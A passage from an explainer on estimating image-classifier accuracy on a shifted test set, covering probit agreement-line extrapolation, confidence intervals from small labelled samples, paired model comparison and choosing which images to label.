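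Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 84.1% of validation images and 69.1% of test images, and another pair agrees on 97.7% and 93.3%. On the probit scale, these points are (1, 0.5) and (2, 1.5), so the line through them has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5. A network with 90% validation accuracy has a probit value of 1.28, so the line predicts a probit value of 0.78 on the test set, or about 78% accuracy.

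In its simplest form, this method can't improve the choice of model, because a rising line keeps the candidates in the same order as their validation accuracies. It can still alert the developer to a problem. If the agreement rates do not fall on a line, the accuracies may not either, and validation accuracy is then a less reliable guide. The method needs a varied group of networks and relies on an observed regularity that a new kind of shift may break.

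### Labelling a few test images

A small labelled sample from the test source avoids these assumptions, as long as the developer draws it at random. If a model has 70% accuracy, the standard error with 200 images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{200}}\approx0.032$$

or 3.2 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6.3 points to either side. The typical absolute error is about 2.6 points. ATC did better than that on ImageNet's natural shifts without any labels, but its error rose to 18 points for unfamiliar kinds of object. The error of the random sample doesn't grow with the size of the shift. The two also work well together, since 200 labels are enough to expose an estimate that is wrong by 18 points.

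Comparing two models on the same images is more precise than these figures suggest. Images that are easy or hard for both models raise or lower both scores together, so only images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If b is the share that only the first model gets right and c the share that only the second gets right, the standard error of the difference is

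$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose two models have accuracies of 72% and 68%, with 8% of images classified correctly only by the first (b) and 4% only by the second (c). With 200 shared images, the standard error of the 4-point difference is 2.4 points. With a separate 200 images for each model, it would be 4.6 points, and matching the precision of the shared sample would take about 700 images per model. Even the shared sample leaves some doubt about which model is better, because it would take about 300 shared images for the difference to be twice its standard error.

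The developer can save more labels by skipping images on which both models give the same answer, since these can't change the difference in accuracy. Suppose the two models disagree on 20% of a large unlabelled collection. Labelling 200 random images from that 20% is about as informative for the comparison as labelling 1,000 random images from the whole collection, and it reduces the standard error to about 1.1 points. The developer can't use these labels alone to estimate either model's accuracy, because they leave out the images on which the models agree.

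A small sample is much less reliable for choosing among many candidates. The best of 50 scores on 200 images can exceed the best true accuracy by up to 9 points on average, according to the inequality Pintelas and Livieris use. It is safer to narrow down the candidates with a larger validation set first and use the labelled test images for the last few.

Choosing which images to label can also make an estimate more accurate. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of choosing 50 to 200 inputs, using digits, driving scenes, film reviews and Android apps. Methods that chose a varied set of inputs estimated accuracy well, and better than methods designed for that purpose. When comparing candidate models, the selection should not depend on one model's confidence, because a sample of the images on which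 model A is least confident will tend to make A look worse than B.
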